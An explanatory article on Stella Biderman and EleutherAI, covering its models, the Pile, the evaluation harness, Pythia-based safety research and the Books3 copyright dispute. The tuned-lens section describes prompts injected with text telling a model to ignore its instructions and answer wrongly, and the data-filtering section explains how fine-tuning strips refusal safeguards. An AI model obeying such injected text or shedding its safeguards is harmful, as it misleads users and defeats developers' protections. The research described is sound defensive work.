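# Stella Biderman's influence on open-source AI and the criticisms of EleutherAI

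## What did EleutherAI build under Stella Biderman, and who built on it?

Stella Biderman is an AI researcher and the executive director of EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute that publishes language models along with the text and software used to make them. The group began in 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted a public counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that year but not released. In 2021 and 2022, EleutherAI released a series of models that were the largest of their type anyone could download, and other laboratories adopted its dataset and testing software. It has also been criticized for including pirated books in the dataset, for making capable models available to anyone, and for its founders' later move to Conjecture, a company that is much more cautious about publishing.

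### Tokens, weights and two degrees of openness

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a series of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by picking one and repeating the process. It calculates those probabilities using a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A "20B" model has 20 billion of them. During training, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text, the pretraining data, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Researchers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

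An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which lets them run the model, study its inner workings and train it further, known as fine-tuning. A fully open model also comes with its pretraining data and training code. If a model recites a paragraph from a novel, a researcher can confirm this with the weights alone, but needs the data to find out whether the model met that paragraph once or five hundred times. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman similarly said that writers can check whether their work was in the training data of EleutherAI's models but cannot do so for closed models.

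### From Discord server to institute

According to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started the group on the chat platform Discord in July 2020. Most early members came from outside academic machine learning. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. There was no formal membership, so anyone could join the server, read the project channels and start helping. Cloud companies and a Google research programme lent the computing power.

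EleutherAI nearly collapsed because its contributors were unpaid. In a retrospective on these years, the group describes a lull after early 2022 so long that members wondered whether it was finished. People had learned on the server how to train large models, a skill that companies pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for, and they left to use it. Gao and Ben Wang went to OpenAI, others to Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion), and Leahy and Black to Conjecture. Biderman also had offers, but she spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit institute instead. She also helped contributors find funding to do part-time the work they had been doing for free.

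EleutherAI announced the institute in March 2023, with Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit in charge and Leahy on the board. Biderman became executive director and head of research, as The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported. She is the only one of the three still listed on EleutherAI's *Staff* page, and she is still executive director. The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff.

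"Under Biderman" is accurate for the institute but not for the models that made the group well known, which came out while Leahy led it. Biderman's part in the early releases varied a good deal, and the papers' author lists and credits are the best evidence of what she did.

| Release | Date | What it is | Biderman's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | December 2020 | Pretraining dataset of about 800 GB | Second of twelve authors, after Gao |
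| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | Models of up to 2.7 billion parameters | Last of five authors |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | Model of 6 billion parameters | Not an author; Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki made it |
| Evaluation Harness | 2021 | Testing software | Third of seventeen authors, after Gao and Jonathan Tow |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | Model of 20 billion parameters | Joint lead author; lead scientist and project manager |
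| Pythia | 2023 | Models for research on how training works | Began and led the project |

Outside accounts tend not to distinguish the projects EleutherAI built from those that it or Biderman only contributed to. Mozilla's short profile *Stella Biderman* lists GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM, VQGAN-CLIP and OpenFold as her work. But EleutherAI calls its role in OpenFold, a protein-folding model, minor, and BLOOM came out of BigScience, a separate international workshop in which she was one of many contributors.

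### In what sense the models were the largest

EleutherAI released all three models under permissive licences, which let anyone use, alter and sell the work. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B used the Apache 2.0 licence. Each release was for a time the largest open model of its kind, though that claim depends heavily on how the category is defined.

Phang and colleagues say that each model was the largest publicly available *decoder-only English* model when it was released. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-3, is a single network that continues a text. In the older encoder-decoder design, one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. Google's mT5, an encoder-decoder model from 2020, had up to 13 billion parameters, so neither GPT-Neo nor GPT-J-6B was the largest open language model overall. Phang and colleagues also exclude an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM,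 another decoder-only English model, because they say it did worse than much smaller models.

Of the EleutherAI models, GPT-NeoX-20B has the strongest claim to having been the largest open language model. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that it was, to their knowledge, the largest *dense* model with public weights, meaning one that uses every weight to process every token. The next largest had 13 billion parameters. They excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, because no public one performed as well as a 10-billion-parameter dense model. In her Senate statement, Biderman said without any of these qualifiers that three EleutherAI models had each been "the largest open source language model in the world". That is roughly right for the last of them but too strong for the first two.

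GPT-NeoX-20B performed better overall than its open rivals but worse than GPT-3. In 32 comparisons that Black and colleagues ran with the strongest of those rivals, Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model, GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22, worse on four and about the same on six. Full-size GPT-3, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, scored 75.2% against GPT-NeoX-20B's 72.0% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, and 40.9% against 25.9% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

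Then EleutherAI stopped trying to build the biggest open model. By the end of 2022, EleutherAI writes, GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped from the largest public model to a three-way tie for sixth, and the largest matched GPT-3 in size. The group had trained large models because researchers had no other way to get one. Once others were releasing them, it could turn to studying how they learn and what goes on inside them, which was why it had wanted the models. Money was another reason for the change. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put the institute's annual budget at under $3 million, and Biderman told the paper that others with far bigger budgets were already building large open models.

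### The training library

GPT-NeoX, the software used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, remained in use after newer models surpassed GPT-NeoX-20B. A model of this size, plus the running totals that training keeps for each weight, does not fit in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). Black and colleagues therefore divided the model's 44 layers into four consecutive stages, each on its own pair of GPUs, and split the arithmetic inside each layer between the two GPUs in the pair. One copy of the model filled a server of eight GPUs. Twelve servers each held a copy, processed different text, and pooled their adjustments to the weights. This layout keeps the heaviest traffic inside a server, where connections are fastest.

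Little of this was new, since the library builds on NVIDIA's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023), which introduced a competing library from Stanford, lists GPT-NeoX as one of Megatron's "many derivatives" and names alternatives from Meta and MosaicML. EleutherAI added a maintained, public version that outsiders could run. Its description of the library, *GPT-NeoX*, lists researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Stability AI, Together.ai, Korea University and Carnegie Mellon among the users. Biderman also told the Senate forum that EleutherAI had worked with Oak Ridge staff to bring language-model training to the laboratory's Summit and Frontier supercomputers.

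### How the evaluation harness scores an answer

The Language Model Evaluation Harness runs models through standard tests so that different laboratories can get the same score for the same model. Getting matching scores is surprisingly hard, even on multiple-choice questions.

The harness does not usually ask the model to write an answer. It takes the question $x$, attaches each candidate answer $a$ in turn, and reads off how probable the model finds that answer. As an answer may run to several tokens, the probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

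$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Each term is zero or below, and a total nearer to zero means a more probable answer. The candidate with the highest total is taken as the model's answer. An extra token can lower the total but never raise it, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. One of several remedies EleutherAI describes is to divide the total by the answer's length in bytes (for plain English, its number of characters). The harness prints the result from the undivided total as `acc` and the result from the divided total as `acc_norm`.

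Take the question "Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?", with invented numbers:

| Answer | Bytes | Log-probability | Divided by bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 6 | **−2.4** | −0.40 |
| Nitrogen | 8 | −4.0 | −0.50 |
| Helium | 6 | −6.0 | −1.00 |
| Carbon dioxide | 14 | −2.8 | **−0.20** |

The model gets the question wrong when the answers are ranked by total score, because oxygen comes first. Dividing each score by the answer's length puts carbon dioxide first, so the same model with the same output gets the question right.

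Dividing by length can also pick the wrong answer. If the question is "Which gas must people breathe in to live?" and oxygen scores −1.2 and carbon dioxide −2.5, the plain totals correctly favour oxygen. Per byte, however, oxygen scores −0.20 and carbon dioxide about −0.18, so the wrong answer wins. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length frequently over-corrects in practice and favours longer answers. His proposed rule, which includes an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be, showed less length bias than either older method.

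Published scores disagreed partly because papers used different scoring rules and often did not say which. On most tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper divided the log-probability of an answer by its number of tokens. On three tests, including ARC, a set of school science questions, it instead subtracted the log-probability of the answer without the question. EleutherAI notes that the only reason given was that this improved performance. The harness avoids dividing by the number of tokens because two models that split text differently would get different scores even if they assigned every sentence the same probability.

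Layout matters even more than length. Some laboratories print the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", which are all equally long. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with scoring the full answers, using the same models. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% with full answers and 26.5% with letters, which is about what guessing would yield. On the harder part, Mistral-7B did better with letters, getting 72.4% instead of 50.1%. The gap between two models can also change. Falcon-7B trailed Llama-2-7B by three points with full answers and by seventeen with letters. Biderman and colleagues remark that if letters had been the custom in 2020, they might well have decided that the Pile was a bad dataset.

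The harness makes such choices visible and repeatable, but not neutral. When conventions conflict, its maintainers generally follow the people who train large models, partly because those people are harder to persuade than the people who only test them. After the company Hugging Face built its Open LLM Leaderboard on the harness, some developers fine-tuned their models to fit the leaderboard's formatting, including the separators used in particular versions of the software.

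### Who used it

EleutherAI counts over 100 million downloads of its models. Its model card, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, showed 878,866 downloads of that model alone in one month of summer 2026. That is a lot for a model more than four years old, but the count doesn't separate downloads by research groups from those by automated tests that fetch the same files every night, so named projects are better evidence of who built on EleutherAI's work.

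- OpenChatKit, a kit for building chatbots that the company Together released in March 2023, had a fine-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B as its main model.
- RWKV grew up as a community project around the Discord server. It revives an older design, the recurrent network, which reads a text token by token and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Its early models trained on the Pile.
- Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, is another challenger to the usual transformer design. They trained it on the Pile with the same amount of text as Pythia and RWKV, so a difference in scores reflected the design and not the reading matter.
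- OLMo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (2024), adapted the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B, the component that cuts text into tokens.

Closed products also used EleutherAI's work. Jurassic-1's developers at AI21 Labs privately confirmed to Black and colleagues that they had trained the commercial model on the Pile. NovelAI, a story-writing service, ran on EleutherAI models.

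EleutherAI promised the intermediate checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received "zero serious requests", according to its retrospective. Demand for checkpoints appeared only with Pythia, which was small enough to study with little compute and had all its checkpoints available to download.

### How much would have happened anyway

Without EleutherAI, other groups would probably have released weights for most comparable models soon anyway. When the group formed, the largest open model in the style of GPT-3 had 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B filled a gap. But Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model arrived in December 2021, six months after GPT-J-6B, and Meta released larger models in May 2022, three months after GPT-NeoX-20B. Judging by those dates, EleutherAI gave outside researchers a head start of several months.

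Black and colleagues used much the same reasoning to defend the release. They argued that it would add little to the race for capability, since the strongest laboratories already had better models and many groups had shown that they could build their own. But if others could so readily replace the model, it is also weaker evidence of lasting influence. The argument does not diminish the benefit to people without money or hardware, which was the group's stated aim.

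Some of the later releases were not independent of EleutherAI, especially BLOOM, which Biderman and other members worked on. Purohit also told The NonProfit Times in 2023 that the group's example had made it easier for researchers elsewhere to persuade their executives to support openness. That may be true, but Purohit is an interested party, and nobody has measured the effect.

The case for influence is stronger for the Pile and the harness. Companies gain much more prestige from releasing a model than from documenting a dataset or maintaining shared test software, and Biderman told the Senate forum that all the incentives pushed developers towards disclosing less. Someone else would have built an evaluation suite, as Stanford did with HELM. It is much less clear whether another group would have published a documented dataset of the Pile's size in 2020 and maintained the test software for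 years afterwards.

EleutherAI's large models are long out of date as working tools, though researchers still study GPT-NeoX-20B and use it as a reference point. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it solved 2.4% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with about a third of the parameters, easily beat it on ARC under either scoring method, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 are several generations further on. They write software and carry out long tasks, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B only continues a text and was never trained as an assistant.

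### Who paid, and whether it mattered

The institute's first backers were mostly companies with a stake in open models. The Decoder listed Stability AI, Hugging Face, the cloud providers CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Kyle Wiggers, a technology journalist, asked in 2023 whether commercially motivated ventures such as Stability AI and Hugging Face might influence EleutherAI's research, despite its claim to be independent.

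Biderman's remarks to The Chronicle of Philanthropy two years later are relevant here, though they don't answer Wiggers directly. She said foundations kept asking her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", a reference to that company's turn from charity to business. She had refused a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million, more than thirty times EleutherAI's annual budget, if the institute gave up its charitable status. By then the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network were supporting the institute alongside Hugging Face and Stability AI. She argued that the field needs experts with no financial interest in the technology's commercial success.

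The refusal is good evidence that she did not want to run a company. It is less relevant to Wiggers's worry that donors could put pressure on a group that stays non-profit. Backers did sometimes benefit. CoreWeave supplied the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, and when the group announced the model in February 2022, a week before releasing the weights, it sent readers to an online service that CoreWeave ran with a partner. This promoted CoreWeave but did not interfere with a result. A slant would do the most harm in the harness, since it affects how models compare and one of the main authors of its 2024 paper worked at Stability AI. Its code is public, so a rival who suspected biased scoring could check for it.

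## What safety research did the open models and data make possible?

In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models built for studying how language models learn. Much of the safety research that the group's openness made possible used these models or copied their design. Some of it needed only the weights, but the rest also needed the training data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints from throughout training, all of which few other developers had published.

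### How Pythia links a behaviour to its data

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy without its near-duplicate documents. Within each set of eight, they trained every model on the same text in the same order.

Training took 143,000 steps. At each step a model read 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and then adjusted its weights:

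$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ tokens per step}$$

$$143{,}000 \times 2{,}097{,}152 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000 \text{ tokens in all}$$

The team trained each model on roughly 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3. They saved the weights before the first step, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for 154 checkpoints per model.

Because the order of the training data is public, a researcher can list what a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. Suppose a model gets a question wrong at step 64,000 and right at step 65,000. EleutherAI's software can reproduce all of the roughly 2.1 billion tokens it was trained on between those steps. The answer may be in those tokens, or they may have completed something the model had begun to learn earlier. To find out, the researcher can return to the earlier checkpoint, remove the suspect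 passages and train again. With only a finished model and secret data, the researcher can see that the model answers the question correctly, but not when it learned to or from what.

The shared order also helps researchers compare models of different sizes. If the 12-billion-parameter model does something that the 1.4-billion-parameter one doesn't, a difference in training data can't be the reason.

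Earlier model families had far fewer checkpoints than Pythia. Biderman and colleagues counted only 30 for some GPT-Neo models, eight for some BLOOM models, and two for some of Meta's OPT models. Pythia's designers kept the batch size and layer design the same at every model size, although they expected this to hurt the smaller models. The models still scored about as well as OPT.

### Pronouns, memorization and arithmetic

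The Pythia paper includes three experiments that no earlier set of models would have allowed. One tested whether the wording of the training data causes gender bias. Biderman and colleagues took four models back to a checkpoint 93% of the way through training and repeated the last 7%, about 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model matches with an occupation, every retrained model gave fewer stereotyped answers. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, barely fell.

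Since nothing else differed, the pronouns must have caused the change. It is less clear how well the tests measure bias. Their designers had not intended them for models that generate text, and scores on the second test, CrowS-Pairs, fluctuated so much during training that the team couldn't tell whether the bias or the test was unstable. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to study training instead of patching finished models, and they write that the literature on gender bias has yet to build on the experiment.

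The memorization experiment began with a prediction. Several of the authors expected a model to memorize more of what it read late in training, as it would have had less time to absorb that text. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. If order makes no difference, memorized sequences should turn up at a constant average rate, $\lambda$ per batch, and the chance of finding $k$ of them in a batch should follow the Poisson distribution:

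$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The fit was very close, so the team concluded that training order had little effect on memorization. According to the 2026 position paper, later studies with better methods overturned that conclusion and confirmed the original prediction. The practical advice still holds. The Pythia paper recommended putting sensitive text at the start of training so that developers could catch memorization early, and the newer results suggest that a model is also less likely to retain text from early in training.

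For the third experiment, the team tested models on addition and multiplication, and counted how often each number had appeared in the training text so far. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better with more common numbers after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Trivia questions showed a similar pattern. Smaller models mostly didn't show it, largely because they got so few answers right. In multiplication, the gap between the most common and rarest numbers widened as training went on. A model with a general procedure for arithmetic should do equally well with both, so the widening gap suggests that the larger models were relying at least partly on recall.

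### Predicting what a large model will memorize

A developer whose dataset contains private records would like to know, before paying to train a model, whether it will memorize them. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast this for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using what smaller Pythia models had memorized and, separately, what the large model itself had memorized partway through training.

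Precision is the share of sequences forecast to be memorized that the finished model did memorize. Recall is the share of memorized sequences that the forecast included. Recall matters more for privacy, since every miss is a passage the finished model could leak. The compute figures below use the paper's rule that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Forecast from | Share of full training cost | Precision | Recall |
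|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4B model, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9B model, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model, after 105 million sequences | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B model, after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

When the smallest model had memorized a sequence, the largest nearly always had too, but the smallest missed four out of five of the sequences that the largest memorized. Identifying more than 90% of those sequences from a partly trained version of the largest model took 86% of a full training run, which saved little compute. Biderman and colleagues concluded that neither method was much use with little compute.

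An earlier draft had been more optimistic. An error in the analysis code had substantially inflated the recall figures for checkpoints, and the authors corrected both the numbers and the conclusions. The position paper nevertheless cites the study as showing that checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller, fully trained models do. The corrected figures don't bear that out in general: the 1.4-billion-parameter model had higher recall than the first 12-billion-parameter checkpoint and cost less. (The comparison is rough, because the checkpoint forecasts covered only the first 23 million sequences.)

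Others have since tried to predict memorization more directly. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a separate network trained to do this, which did better on large models and on text that the language model had not memorized. In 2026 Biderman and her co-authors still listed how to predict memorization as an open question.

### The tuned lens

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an output. This matters for safety because a model can give an acceptable answer for bad reasons. The tuned lens shows how a prediction develops inside the model.

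A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers (5,120 in the largest Pythia model). After the last layer, a matrix converts the list into a score for every possible next token. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist applied that matrix to the hidden states from earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This "logit lens" worked on GPT-2 but was unreliable on other models. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, for example, the top prediction was often the input token.

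The trouble is that earlier layers can encode information differently from the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore added a translation step. Biderman was one of the eight authors. For each layer $\ell$ they trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and a list of offsets $b_\ell$ to convert the hidden state $h_\ell$ into the form that the final matrix $W_U$ expects:

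$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. The model's own weights stay fixed while the lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the lens were trained on correct answers instead, it might learn facts that the model lacks.

The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens on Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of the hidden state to check that the lens was relying on information the models use. The parts whose removal most changed the lens's predictions also tended to be those that most changed the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in one layer of Pythia-410M.

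The researchers also tested whether the tuned lens could detect malicious instructions. They inserted text into Pythia-12B's prompts telling it to ignore its instructions and answer wrongly, then looked for unusual patterns in how its predictions developed across its layers. This method detected the inserted text perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that used only the middle layer did as well or better on almost all of them, so the results give little reason to prefer the tuned lens.

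In principle, the lens needs only a model's weights, but open data made the work easier. The team could fit lenses for Pythia on text held back from the Pile, whereas for OPT they needed help from a member of Meta's team. They also needed Pythia's checkpoints to find that questions whose answers took longer to settle during training tended to take more layers to settle in the finished model.

### Sparse autoencoders, and who gets the credit

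Single neurons are hard to interpret, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for those directions in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M:

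1. They ran a model on text from the Pile and recorded the hidden state $x$ at one layer, which is 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M.
2. They trained a small second network, the autoencoder, to turn $x$ into a longer list $c$ and then rebuild $x$ from it. In their main comparison $c$ had twice as many numbers as $x$.
3. They penalized large totals in $c$, so that most of its numbers were zero for any given token.
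4. They took each number in $c$ as one feature, and looked at which text made it high.

With $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt state and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty, the network minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

GPT-4 then wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict where the feature would be active. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as actions by a subject or object scored −0.11. On average the features were easier to describe than single neurons, but their advantage over the best alternative was nearly gone by the last layer. The autoencoder also lost information. When the team replaced one layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, Pythia-70M's perplexity, a measure of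 its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

Biderman later named this paper online as an example of EleutherAI's interpretability work when describing a $2.6 million grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended. This surprised a commenter, who had thought that people at Apollo Research, a safety organization, did most of the work and that EleutherAI only supplied computing power. Biderman replied that Hoagy Cunningham had started a thread in the Discord server's community projects channel and the work had moved there. Three of the five authors chose to list EleutherAI as an affiliation.

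The paper's author list supports Biderman on that point, and only one author, Lee Sharkey, lists Apollo as an affiliation. But by her own account, EleutherAI invites any volunteer on a project it organizes to use its name, so the affiliation is weaker evidence than a university's would be. The acknowledgements credit outside funders and a training programme with supporting individual authors, and Biderman with commenting on a draft. "Community project hosted by EleutherAI" seems a fair description. Nobody disputes that the experiments ran on Pythia and the Pile.

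The method has since become popular, and its weaknesses are better understood. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. In one, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Editing its hidden states directly scored 84.5, against 42.3 for editing through autoencoder features, though the two methods were applied to different layers. Other researchers got similar interpretability scores from autoencoders fitted to trained models and to models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Belrose co-authored a 2025 study, which the position paper cites, showing that autoencoders with different random starts can find different features in the same model. So a feature that people can easily describe may not be one the model uses.

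### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Anyone with the weights can typically remove them with a few hundred more training steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data makes a model harder to corrupt through further training. The paper credits Biderman with the original idea.

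For safety, the team used fairly harmless biology related to weapons, as covered by a public test called WMDP-Bio, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed a keyword filter built from 24,453 documents on such topics. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, using less than 1% as much computing as training. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

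The team then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using the architecture of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. When the team scored each possible answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't weaken the filtered models' resistance either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

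O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Someone able to run 100 could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but they don't know how good the data would have to be. They published their models and code but not the text they had filtered out, which was unusual for EleutherAI. In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) called the work a proof of concept and said that filtering accurately at scale is very hard.

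Filtering cannot stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked against retraining and supplied text together. Filtering also seems to do little against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. The researchers suspect this is because such behaviour, unlike technical knowledge, doesn't depend on precise facts from a small number of documents.

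Researchers have followed up on the idea. *DETER* (2026) is about suppressing knowledge during pretraining, and *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking dual-use text instead of deleting it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering in biological models, whose developers already relied on it although nobody had tested how well it resists tampering.

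### Do results from small models still hold?

Like GPT-NeoX-20B, the Pythia models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so results from them may not apply to those models. Even among the Pythia models, results varied with size. The link between accuracy and word frequency was barely visible below 2.8 billion parameters, and the smallest model was a poor predictor of what the largest would memorize.

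Some findings seem to carry over across model sizes. The position paper cites a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, who followed the internal mechanisms behind particular tasks across model sizes and checkpoints. The broad mechanisms stayed the same, but the individual neurons involved kept changing. Models of various sizes and designs also learn the frequencies of single tokens first, then pairs, then triples. Yet Biderman and her co-authors say that success at one scale offers "limited guidance at the next". Developers are good at forecasting a model's average error in predicting text and its scores on some tests.

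The most direct evidence on how model size affects data filtering is encouraging, but it comes from even smaller models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that Rathi and Radford (2026) found filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Their largest had 1.8 billion parameters. Experiments at this scale can't rule out that a much stronger model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did read.

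Outside researchers can fit a tuned lens or a sparse autoencoder to any current model whose weights they can download. To repeat the pronoun experiment or the memorization forecasts, they would also need the model's training data and checkpoints.

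## Did the Pile infringe copyright, and what did EleutherAI change?

Because anyone could download the Pile, researchers could trace what Pythia had learned back to its training text. But the download included nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site, almost all of them in copyright. EleutherAI both trained models on these books and distributed copies of them. No court has ruled on whether it broke the law by publishing them, but US rulings about other developers suggest that training a model on such books is easier to defend than distributing copies.

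### What the Pile contained

The Pile combined 22 datasets, 886 GB in all. As Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile*, they wanted more variety than web pages alone could give, and they repeated the sources they thought best. Books3, at 108 GB, was the second-largest component. One pass through the Pile covers Books3 one and a half times, and all the repeats together bring the total to 1,347 GB. Its share of the training text is therefore

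$$\frac{108.4 \times 1.5}{1{,}346.7} \approx 12.1\%$$

The team liked books for their length because it wanted models that could follow a long text and tell a coherent story. The average document in Books3 is more than a hundred times as long as the average web page in the Pile.

The books came from Bibliotik, a members-only file-sharing site. Shawn Presser, an independent developer and one of the Pile paper's twelve authors, turned them into a dataset called Books3. According to Huckabee, Kinnaman and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which opened a lawsuit over the books, he downloaded a copy of Bibliotik from an archive site called The Eye. He then converted the e-books to plain text with an updated version of a program by the hacker Aaron Swartz. Presser wanted independent developers to have training data as good as OpenAI's. The dataset's name alludes to Books1 and Books2,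 two collections OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

### What the team said about permission

Gao and colleagues were unusually frank about where their data came from. For each component, they recorded whether the data was freely available online, whether using it complied with the host's terms of service, and whether the authors had consented. If consent was in doubt, they recorded it as not given. They classed all six components below as freely available.

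| Component | Size | Share of training text | Within host's terms | Authors' consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 244 GB | 18.1% | Yes | No |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 97 GB | 14.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Books3 | 108 GB | 12.1% | No | No |
| GitHub (code) | 102 GB | 7.6% | Yes | No |
| English Wikipedia | 7 GB | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| YouTube Subtitles | 4 GB | 0.6% | No | No |

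Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the books' owners had not authorized anyone to post them, but argued that including such datasets did little further harm because others had already spread them widely. This argument is weak for Books3, because Presser announced it on 25 October 2020, only about two months before EleutherAI released the Pile, and Meta later took its copy from the Pile.

Gao and colleagues defended their copying as fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. Gao and colleagues said that their use was non-commercial, that it was transformative because nobody reads a training set as a book, and that models need whole texts to learn long-range connections. They also said that people who discuss the legality of training seldom acknowledge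 that *distributing* other people's data may infringe copyright too.

A year later, Biderman was the lead author of a fuller account, *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), which described Books3 as "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works". The datasheet repeated the claim of fair use and confirmed that nobody had notified the works' authors or given them a way to withdraw. It also said that the Pile contained no copyrighted text in its original form, because EleutherAI had heavily processed everything. This is hard to reconcile with the Pile paper, which lists Books3 among the datasets that the team used with minimal processing. Converting a book to plain text removes its typesetting but leaves the words readable.

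The datasheet also undercuts the non-commercial defence. EleutherAI released the Pile under the MIT License, which allows commercial use, and companies took it up.

### Takedowns and lawsuits

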